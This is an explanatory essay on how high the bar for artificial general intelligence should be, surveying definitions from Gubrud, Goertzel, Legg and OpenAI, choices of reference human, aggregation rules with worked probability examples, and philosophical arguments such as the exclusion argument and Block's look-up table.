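# How high the bar for artificial general intelligence should be, and what a fair test of it requires

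## What artificial general intelligence has meant and why the human bar is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose broad cognitive ability meets some human-based standard, but people disagree about what that standard should be. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released the company's GPT-6 Astra model and told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then also declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

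Whether they were right depends on what the term means, and since 1997 it has meant several things.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud is the first person known to have used the term "artificial general intelligence". In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would upset the balance between military powers. The paper used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind. Later quotations tend to omit the industrial and military context. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the passage without the words "industrial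 or military", which makes it read like a remark about minds in general. Gubrud was concerned with machines that could replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Such machines did not have to be conscious or have any other competence the job did not require.

Gubrud also doubted that machines would stop at the human level. A computer that merely reproduced human reasoning would not get tired, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without sending each copy through twenty years of education. It would therefore probably surpass human capability immediately. Gubrud expected real systems to take unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence, so treating "human level" as a single point on a line was a problem from the start.

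The term as now used has a separate origin. Around 2001, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls finding that title too controversial and emailing friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel's recollection, quoted in *A note on AGI as concept* (2022), has "2002 or so". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel objected to "Real AI" because narrow AI is also real in its own sense.

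Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task. The famous example at the time was Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Some researchers thought such projects had pulled the field away from its first ambition, a broadly capable and humanlike machine. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as an attempt to return to that ambition. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, took it as a pejorative aimed at everybody else in the field. Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial general intelligence* (2007) gives some support to Bryson's reading, because it distinguishes AGI work from "run-of-the-mill" AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term.

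The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, covers AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". They must also be able to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve new ones "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". The definition does not mention people, and its only indication of the level required is the word "reasonable", although Goertzel remembers the book's subject as AI with capabilities "at the human level and beyond".

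OpenAI returned to defining AGI by comparison with humans. Its charter, which The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), contains what is probably the most quoted definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has also used other wording, such as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but doesn't define the term.

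### Different wordings, different bars

These definitions differ so much that two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it was AGI. One imaginary system does everything a competent office clerk does, equally well, understands its own limits about as well as the clerk, and learns new duties at about the same rate. It has a good claim to be AGI under Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, but it fails under OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people. A second imaginary system beats people at sixty per cent of all paid work but cannot learn anything new after its release. It satisfies the charter, if "most" means more than half, but fails Goertzel and Pennachin's requirement of learning. It also fails Gubrud's definition, because sixty per cent is far short of essentially any phase of operations.

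The charter is also unclear about which "humans" it means. Outperforming humans at surgery presumably means outperforming surgeons, which sets the bar for that task far above what an ordinary adult can do. But because the charter says "most", a system could fail at a large minority of jobs and still meet the standard. OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", is even less clear. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded to it with "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.

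The range of tasks expected of AGI has changed over the years, along with the required level of performance. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1970 a machine that would "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". A test often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Both are modest demands by human standards, and both need a body. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions then dropped the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Tasks that ordinary people do without thinking can drop out of a definition because they are hard for machines, which is some reason to doubt any claim that the bar has only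 ever moved up.

### Breadth, level and superintelligence

Much of the confusion comes from treating breadth and level of ability as one quantity. Musser separates them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. To do this well, it has to pick up grammar and a good deal about the world, and people can then use the same program to translate, summarise, write software or answer questions. OpenAI's GPT models, including Astra, build on this idea with much further training and access to other software.

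Superintelligence refers to a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all areas. The researchers who took up the term AGI in its early years expected AGI to turn into superintelligence, and Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. He sets a much lower bar himself, and argued with Peter Norvig in 2023 that the language models of that year were already AGI because of their breadth. If breadth alone is enough, a system can perform weakly and still be AGI. If AGI must also be superhuman, a machine that matched an ordinary adult at everything would not qualify, and the term would no longer be distinct from superintelligence.

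Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, holds that neither machines nor people have it, because different problems call for different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, are poor long-term planners partly because they learn fast and flexibly. If Gopnik is right, "human-level" can only be shorthand for a long list of separate comparisons, though the results of those comparisons may still be worth knowing.

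### How people and machines are compared

Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Because tests differ in difficulty, a score alone does not show how a model compares with people. The AGI Society's collected results for Astra include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on a test named AutomationBench. Hardly anyone outside research mathematics could solve even one of those FrontierMath problems, while an ordinary person might score higher or lower than 41.4% on AutomationBench.

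The missing element is a human baseline, the measured performance of a defined sample of people on the same test the machine takes. With a baseline, an evaluator can turn a score into a percentile, the share of the sample that the system outperforms. A system at the 50th percentile does about as well as the person in the middle, and one at the 99th beats nearly everyone who took the test. The percentile depends on who is in the sample. The same score could fall at the 95th percentile among adults in general and at the 10th among professional mathematicians.

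Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with people on ten cognitive faculties, which are broad mental abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning, and plotting the results as a profile. They expect current systems to have jagged profiles, far above people on some faculties and far below them on others. They distinguish three groups of systems: those below the human median on at least one faculty, those above it on all ten, and those that reach the 99th percentile on all ten. People use "human-level" for both the second and third groups, though the third meets a much higher standard.

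Suppose a system scores at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and at the 20th on the tenth, say attention. Its average percentile is about 91, which sounds well beyond an ordinary person. It fails if it must reach at least the median on every faculty, but passes if it must do so only on "most" of them, to borrow the charter's word. The same scores can therefore pass or fail depending on the aggregation rule, meaning the rule that turns many scores into one verdict.

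### Why uneven ability made the question urgent

We can learn a lot about a person's abilities from a few tests, because people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this pattern to a common "g factor", while others explain it differently. Whatever the cause, the pattern lets us assume many abilities in everyday life without checking them. For example, someone who can do research mathematics can almost certainly follow a bus timetable.

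Moravec's paradox, from 1988, is the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Mitchell makes a related complaint about giving AI systems the bar exam or the SAT. A person with a given score can usually do certain other things, but a machine with the same score may not be able to do them, and it may have reached the score by repeating material from its training data.

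The definition of "human-level" matters when a system is brilliant at mathematics, say, but weak at something ordinary. People who have in mind the best mathematicians, or an average over many abilities, will call it human-level or better. People who have in mind the things any adult can be relied on to do will say it falls short, and may consider the mathematics irrelevant. The choice of definition hardly mattered while machines were worse than people at nearly everything, because they met none of the definitions. It also wouldn't matter for a machine that beat every person at every task, because that machine would meet all of them.

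Brockman described the same change in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had at first expected a point in time that everyone would recognise as AGI, but people turned out to have their own definitions, and AGI is an "almost" blurry thing. That may be an accurate account of how people talk, but it is less help to anyone who has to write the term into a rule. Some governments' AI strategies and policies refer to AGI, and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that building one regulation to fit all of its definitions is impossible.

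The question of how high to set the bar for artificial general intelligence is easily confused with the question of how to test fairly whether a machine has cleared it. The bar could be what an ordinary adult can do, the best human performance on each task, or something no person has managed. Someone who has chosen one of these still has to decide which test conditions to use, and the conditions can change the score. The ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra under two arrangements on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which drops the player into unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

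## Which human: the possible reference points, from the typical adult to all of humanity

Calling a system "human-level" only makes sense relative to a reference human, meaning the person, group or composite whose performance sets the bar. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the phrase has no defined comparator, because people differ in culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools. This is a fair objection to the phrase on its own, but it doesn't apply to a specific reference such as "the median score of Dutch adults on this test, without a calculator", which anyone with the funding can measure. Researchers have proposed at least seven reference humans, and the highest sets a far higher bar than the lowest.

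### The typical adult

The best-known low bar comes from Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said a "minimal AGI" can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do" and is "no longer failing in ways that we would find surprising" in a person. He had used nearly the same wording in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

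"Full AGI" is a later stage that requires AI to "achieve the full spectrum of what's possible with human cognition". Some people invent theories in physics or write great symphonies, and Legg pointed out that building a machine with typical human abilities would not show that we know how to build one that can do these things. The reference for full AGI therefore includes Mozart and Einstein as well as the typical person used as the reference for minimal AGI.

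Legg's examples of typical abilities are seeing that the smaller-looking of two cars in a picture is actually bigger but further away, counting the lines that come out of a point in a diagram, and learning a new job over some months. Most adults can do all three, but Helen Keller, the deaf-blind author, could not have done the first two.

"Typical" can also mean two slightly different things. It can select tasks, limiting the test to what most people can do, or it can set the required score on every task at the median person's score. The Decoder took Legg in the first sense, summarising minimal AGI as the cognitive tasks "most humans typically perform". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the median human in the second sense. Neither reading requires a machine to play the oboe, because most people can't and the median score is roughly zero. But for remembering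 a shopping list, which nearly everyone can do to some extent, the first reading requires acceptable performance, while the second requires the machine to do as well as the median person.

### Adults with some schooling

Burnell and colleagues narrow the reference group to adults with at least the equivalent of an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma. They reason that real situations call for knowledge that people usually develop through formal education, but they want the sample to be otherwise demographically representative. Michael Faraday, who had little schooling and became a bookbinder's apprentice at fourteen, would qualify only if his own reading counted as "the equivalent".

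*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a higher bar, "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI on how usable they are, gives this one high marks for a precise reference class. Those marks seem generous, because "well-educated" could cover both a newly qualified nurse and a professor of law, and population norms describe the general public, not its well-educated part.

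A well-educated person can still fail the test. Clive Wearing, a British musicologist and conductor, lost the ability to form lasting new memories after a brain infection in 1985. He could still play the piano, but he would fail any test of storing new information. The AI systems of 2024 and 2025 had a similar gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that they were highly proficient in areas that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits, notably in long-term memory storage, and concludes that they did not match a well-educated adult.

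### The median skilled adult and the levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scale called the Levels of AGI, with separate axes for performance and generality. A system counts as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below reflect the state of AI in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
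|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | People doing tasks through software, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models on short essays and simple code | Not yet achieved |
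| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

The word "skilled" limits the comparison group to people who have the skill being tested. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. For chess it would mean chess players, and for surgery, surgeons. A score at the 50th percentile of surgeons is far above the median adult's, so "Competent" is a much higher bar than it sounds for anything that takes years to learn.

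This rule is hard to follow consistently. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people can draw. But the rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw, and the rating might have been lower against professional illustrators. Genewein and colleagues describe their AGI as median human-level on most cognitive tasks and equate it with Competent AGI. Under the rule, however, an AI that reads X-rays should be compared with the median radiologist, not the median human, who cannot read them. Legg is an author of both papers, so this is probably loose wording and not a disagreement, but it moves the bar a long way for every skilled trade.

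No person may qualify as Competent across most cognitive tasks. Even John von Neumann, who did important work in mathematics, physics, economics and computer design, would almost certainly have fallen below the median practitioner in anaesthetics, tax law, Korean interpreting and hundreds of other fields.

### From the top one per cent to all of humanity

The height of a 99th-percentile bar also depends on the comparison group. Burnell and colleagues use adults with an upper secondary education, many of whom hardly play chess, so a good club player might reach the 99th percentile in that game. The Exceptional level on the Morris scale is set relative to people who play, so the same club player would not reach it.

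Burnell and colleagues mention a stronger test, matching the highest score in the sample on every faculty. They note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum depends on one person, and it tends to rise as the sample grows. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 people averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. An evaluator could therefore raise the bar just by recruiting more people.

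The best-human-per-task standard applies the same idea to everyone alive or, in some versions, everyone who has ever lived. The bar for each task is the performance of the best person at it. Legg's full AGI is close to this standard. Neither Einstein nor Mozart would meet it on every task, because Einstein would fail on opera and Mozart on gravitation.

People sometimes adopt this standard without noticing. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an online essay, points out that "anything a human can do on a computer" sounds like an ordinary level of ability but literally covers what any human can do, including geniuses. The September 2026 launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, has a similar ambiguity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Legg and his fellow directors Demis Hassabis and James Manyika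 define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This definition is near minimal AGI if it means an ordinary brain, and near full AGI if it means every brain. Legg also told the Financial Times that declaring AGI achieved was premature. The essay said that current systems still failed some basic tasks, which would count against them on either reading.

The highest reference point is a group of people working together. Genewein and colleagues use it to define superintelligence, not AGI, as a system that outperforms large collectives of experts, recruited from the whole human population, on virtually all tasks people care about. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The machine must reliably beat that group and finish perhaps ten times faster, within a year.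 The largest experiments at CERN, with thousands of physicists each, are smaller than the imagined group.

The date of 2010 is there because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a bar defined by human performance keeps moving. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. Fixing the technology at an earlier date and limiting the time to ten years rules this out. The lower bars have the same problem, though less dramatically, since the median adult in 1800, for example, could not read.

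Genewein and colleagues describe a system that falls between their two definitions, performing at expert level, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks. They say this would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Legg's full AGI reaches at least that level, so a machine that counts as "full AGI" in the podcast could also count as a form of superintelligence in the paper.

### How high the bar is, and how many bars there are

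The choice of reference human determines how well a system must do each task, but not how many tasks it must do that well. Discussions of AGI often conflate these two requirements, although a definition can set a low bar for one and a high bar for the other.

| Standard | Bar on each part | Parts a system must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | What people can typically do | Every task |
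| AGI for Genewein and colleagues | Median human | Most tasks |
| The middle profile of Burnell and colleagues | Median adult with upper secondary education | All ten faculties |
| AGI in *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated adult | All of them, for a score of 100% |
| Competent AGI for Morris and colleagues | Median adult who has the skill | Most tasks, with the share left open |
| Legg's full AGI | Best human performance | The full spectrum of human cognition |
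| Superintelligence for Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts | Virtually all tasks |

Legg's standard for minimal AGI is low, since it requires only what people can typically do, but it allows no failures. To test for it, Legg would assemble a suite of perhaps thousands of tasks with known typical human performance, and a system would have to pass every one. A team would then spend a month or two looking for another cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team could look inside the system and try whatever it liked, and if it found even one such task, the system would fail. If it found none, Legg would accept that the system was an AGI for most practical purposes.

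Morris and colleagues are more forgiving. They require a Competent AGI to perform at the Competent level on "most" cognitive tasks, and they decline to give a percentage, though they expect it to be very high and "probably not 100%". They allow some failures because individual people are also inconsistent across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. But they also write that showing a system is not an AGI simply requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a system that passed 95% of the benchmark would qualify under the first but could still be disqualified under the second for the tasks it failed.

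*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a serious argument for requiring machines to be adequate in every domain, because in people an extreme deficiency in one area usually impairs everyday functioning. Burnell and colleagues likewise expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. But requiring adequacy in every domain is different from requiring the median in each.

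### How many people would pass on every faculty

Suppose a test measures ten faculties, and a person passes by scoring above the median on all ten. Half the population would pass on any one faculty, but fewer than half would pass the whole test unless the same people scored above the median on every faculty.

If the faculties are independent, so that a good memory doesn't predict good reasoning or attention, the chance is the same as that of tossing ten heads in a row: one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024.

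People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so human abilities are not independent. Suppose instead that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two scores always rise and fall together.

One way to produce this pattern is to build each score from two equal parts. The first part, G, is the person's general component and enters all ten scores. The second part is specific to one faculty, so there are ten of these, S₁ to S₁₀. All eleven numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score on the first faculty is (G + S₁)/√2, the second is (G + S₂)/√2, and so on. Dividing by √2 keeps the standard deviation at 1. Any two scores share G, which supplies half the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.5.

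The median score is 0, so a person is above the median on the first faculty when G + S₁ is greater than 0, which means S₁ is greater than −G. To be above the median on all ten, the person needs all ten S values to be greater than −G. A normal distribution centred on 0 is symmetrical, so −G behaves like another draw from it. The person therefore needs −G to be the smallest of eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11, about 9%.

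That pass rate is far higher than 1 in 1,024, but ten out of eleven people still fail a test that sets an "average" pass mark for each part.

The same reasoning shows how much the aggregation rule matters, even when the bar on each faculty stays at the median. Since −G is equally likely to hold any rank among the eleven draws, a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of faculties from zero to ten. Five of those eleven outcomes are six or more, so about 45% of people are above the median on a majority of faculties. Two are nine or more, so about 18% pass if the rule allows one failure.

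If the bar is raised to the 99th percentile, only about 9.4 people in a million pass, or roughly 1 in 100,000. The cut-off on each faculty is now 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so G + S must exceed 2.33 × √2, or about 3.29, for all ten faculties. The shortcut with eleven equal draws no longer works because of the extra 3.29. Instead, one takes each possible value of G, works out the chance that all ten S values are large enough, and averages over the distribution of G. Those who pass tend to have a general component about four standard deviations above the mean, which only about one person in 30,000 reaches. If the faculties were independent, only 1 person in 100 billion billion would pass, and 100 billion billion is far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

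These figures assume that the scores are jointly normal and free of measurement error, and that every pair has the same correlation, though real correlations vary from pair to pair. The value of 0.5 is a convenient round number. With a higher correlation, more people would pass all ten parts, but unless the correlation is perfect, fewer people pass all ten than pass any single part.

Requiring even a modest score on every part therefore makes a test demanding overall. For half of all people to pass all ten faculties in this example, the pass mark on each would have to drop to about the 14th percentile, or to about the 7th if the faculties were independent. Legg's low bar on each task makes more sense given this effect, but in a suite of thousands of tasks, even a very low bar on each can leave few people able to pass them all. If 99.9% of people can do each of 1,000 independent tasks, only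 37% can do all of them.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as able to match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the human sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but the half it matches differs from one faculty to the next. If the correlations between faculties were 0.5, a system exactly at the median on all ten would match or beat only 1 person in 11 on every faculty. Another 1 in 11 would beat the system on every faculty, and the other 9 would be better than it at some and worse at others.

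### The median person after some training

Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, so a machine that doesn't know them either could match the median human at the game. Few people would call that human-level play. In the comments on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, one reader suggested instead requiring the level of the median human "who has been given one month of training". For chess, the reader expected an AGI to reach a rating of about 1,000, the strength of a casual player.

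Allowing a month's training raises the bar by different amounts for different tasks. The bar hardly moves for following a conversation, which adults have practised all their lives. For chess, it rises from no skill to casual play. For surgery, it rises from no skill to very little, because a month is too short to learn to operate safely.

The essay's author agreed in a reply but preferred "appropriate training" to a fixed month. That handles surgery better, but the height of the bar then depends on who decides what is appropriate. If it means the full course that professionals take, the bar for each profession approaches the level of its practitioners. It may stay somewhat below that level, because surgeons and chess players are not a random sample of the population. They chose the activity, often because they were good at it, and surgeons also had to pass a selection process. The median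 skilled adult of Morris and colleagues therefore differs from the median person after training in having been selected as well as having practiced.

No single person meets the trained standard in every skill either. Practicing each of 200 skills for a month would take nearly seventeen years, and by the end a person would have forgotten much of what they learned early on. The standard combines the abilities of 200 ordinary people, each trained in a different skill.

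The comparison must also take the machine's own training into account. The essay notes that no system could know a particular organisation's classified procedures "from the factory", any more than a new employee could, and would give the machine the same training as a person. A language model may already have read thousands of chess games before the test starts, but it has never seen the classified procedures. A test on those procedures therefore measures how well the machine and the person each learn from scratch. Legg said in December 2025 that AI systems were still not very good at this kind of learning, over an extended period in a new job.

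## The argument that a standard people fail cannot define general intelligence

No single person meets the best-human-per-task standard, and only about one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on ten moderately correlated faculties. Some researchers and philosophers conclude that standards like these cannot be standards of general intelligence. Their reasoning, the exclusion argument, has four steps:

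1. People have general intelligence.
2. If the clearest examples of something fail a standard, it is a standard of something else.
3. Nearly everyone fails the best-human-per-task standard and any superhuman standard.
4. So these are not standards of general intelligence.

The fourth step follows from the first three, but this conclusion only limits how high the bar can be. People who use the argument to announce that AGI has arrived also need evidence that a particular machine meets the bar.

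### Three versions of the argument

Legg made this argument in one line on Twitter in 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him in *No Virginia AGI is not imminent* as saying that some people now wanted to set the bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it". Legg took this as a sign of how much progress AI had made.

That was closer to a jibe than an argument, but Legg explained the reasoning on Google DeepMind's podcast in 2025. He said we believe that people have some sort of general intelligence, and a minimal bar much above typical ability would demand things that many people can't do. He also said the bar shouldn't be lower, because the machine would then fail at things we expect of people. Without this second reason, the exclusion argument would allow a bar as low as understanding a simple sentence, since everybody can pass that.

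The 2025 essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* calls people the "quintessential examples of general intelligence" and objects that almost all of them fail the usual definitions. It suggests more modest terms. "Baby AGI" can solve new problems at a level well into the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack long-term memory or perception, and "strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. The essay also warns that a genius-level definition makes AGI sound distant and hides how fast machines are improving. This is a good reason to name the lower milestones, but it has no bearing on what general intelligence is.

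The fullest version of this argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment article in Nature by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They take a common informal definition of general intelligence, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and ask which human it refers to. Marie Curie would fail a standard of top expertise in every field because, despite her Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, she was not an expert in number theory. Einstein would fail a standard of competence at everything because he couldn't speak Mandarin. They conclude that a definition that excludes essentially everybody must be about something other than general intelligence.

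Chen and colleagues then list four things that general intelligence does not require:

- perfection, so a system can make mistakes in a field and still be intelligent in it
- universality, so it can lack some abilities altogether
- human similarity, so it need not work the way a brain does
- superintelligence, so it need not exceed people.

A standard for general intelligence that required perfection, abilities without gaps or superintelligence would exclude people. The exclusion argument doesn't work against a requirement of human similarity, because every person meets it. Chen and colleagues reject that requirement on separate grounds, appealing to our willingness to call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us by radio.

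Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence in machines into three grades, which Johnson summarises for the University of California. The lowest, Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert grade includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman grade consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they held that the leading language models had reached the first two. They don't require the third, since very few people reach it either.

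### How many people a standard may exclude

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view, which Gopnik shares, that nobody does. Given that assumption, the argument works easily against the best-human-per-task standard. But it also works against much lower standards, which is awkward for the argument's supporters.

Legg's 2023 definition, as Marcus quotes it, required "better than typical human performance" on virtually every cognitive task that most people can manage. If "typical" means the median, most people fail this test. In the example of ten faculties with correlations of 0.5, only 1 person in 11 is above the median on all ten, and about 18% are above it on at least nine. On that reading, Legg proposed a bar that most humans wouldn't pass in the same message in which he teased others for doing so. His later wording, the things "people can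 typically do", avoids this problem if it means adequate performance rather than a median score.

Anyone who uses the exclusion argument has to say how many people a standard may exclude. Legg and the online essay object to definitions that most people fail. This objection rules out the genius-level definitions it was aimed at, but also any requirement to reach the median on every faculty. Chen and colleagues object only to definitions that almost everyone fails, which might allow a median requirement that 9% of people meet. The first objection is stronger and more interesting, but it rules out more of the tests that researchers have proposed.

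### Definitions and one-way tests

A sensible rule for definitions is that a standard is wrong if the clearest examples fail it. A definition of "bird" that left out robins and sparrows, for example, would need correcting. The rule applies to anything a system must do to count as generally intelligent.

The argument does not apply if a researcher treats passing a very hard test as evidence of general intelligence but infers nothing from failure. Similarly, finishing a marathon proves that a person can walk, although most people who can walk couldn't finish one. Chen and colleagues use their expert grade this way, and they remark that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

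A one-way test is less reliable for machines, however, because a machine with uneven abilities may succeed at a very hard task and still fail at an easy one.

### Chimpanzees and the inflated human

Psychologists who study animals have had this dispute for decades. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner named one side's mistake "anthropofabulation": tying a mental capacity to human performance while overestimating how well people typically perform.

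Buckner's example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Researchers largely agree that chimpanzees have some success in responding to what another chimpanzee can see when they are competing, but mostly fail when the situation calls for cooperation. Josep Call and Michael Tomasello count the competitive successes as theory of mind, but Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli don't, because they think a genuine theory of mind must let an animal represent mental states explicitly and reason about them across very different situations.

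More experiments alone can't resolve this, because the two sides use different definitions. Buckner objects that people seldom meet the stricter definition. Povinelli has conceded that "most of the time" people don't rely on the ability he describes in everyday dealings with others. They read faces and postures instead, as chimpanzees do.

Penn and Povinelli use *ms* for a state in one animal's mind that tracks a mental state in another's. No such tracking is perfect, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be, and in how many kinds of situation, to count. Buckner adds *ms+* for the reliability of a typical person and *ms++* for that of people at their best. Requiring *ms+* favours our own species, but there may be good reasons for it. Anthropofabulation means requiring *ms++* in the belief that anything less is not the real ability.

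The typical-adult standard for AGI corresponds to *ms+*. The best-human-per-task standard goes beyond even *ms++*, because it combines the best performances of different people.

David Hume noticed the same habit in 1739, when he complained that philosophers explained the mind by a refinement of thought beyond the capacity of animals and "even of children and the common people in our own species". Buckner turns this complaint into a rule that researchers should choose criteria typical people can satisfy, and apply them to people as sceptically as to animals. Researchers can still study exceptional ability, provided they give it its own name. The rule doesn't establish that chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and Buckner grants that a biased argument can still reach the right answer.

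Buckner later applied the idea to AI. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that researchers examine machine performance very critically but pay little attention to how they choose and score the human equivalent. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* examines four common criticisms of neural networks, which include language models: that they need too much data, are brittle, are inscrutable, and exploit the scoring instead of learning real solutions. Buckner finds a biased comparison with people in all four.

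The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan gave the field a second rule, that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. Buckner thinks researchers should follow both rules, Hume's to avoid demanding too much ability and Morgan's to avoid accepting too little evidence that the animal has it. Many of the replies to Chen and colleagues are about whether there is enough evidence of ability and don't address how much ability to require.

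### The look-up table

Chen and colleagues point out that we infer people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that "the same applies to artificial systems". In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed this. Maudlin wrote that a large enough look-up table could handle any task that consists of typing and reading, and that nobody would call it intelligent.

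The philosopher Ned Block made this argument famous in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He describes a machine that stores a list of every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one party comes across as an ordinary, sensible person. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that opens with the same remark and prints the reply. After each later remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next reply. The machine converses well, but whoever compiled the list did all the thinking.

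Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, but he doesn't require the system to work as people do. He imagines Martians whose minds work differently from ours, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny them intelligence for that reason. So someone can accept the look-up table argument and still agree with Chen and colleagues that similarity to humans is unnecessary.

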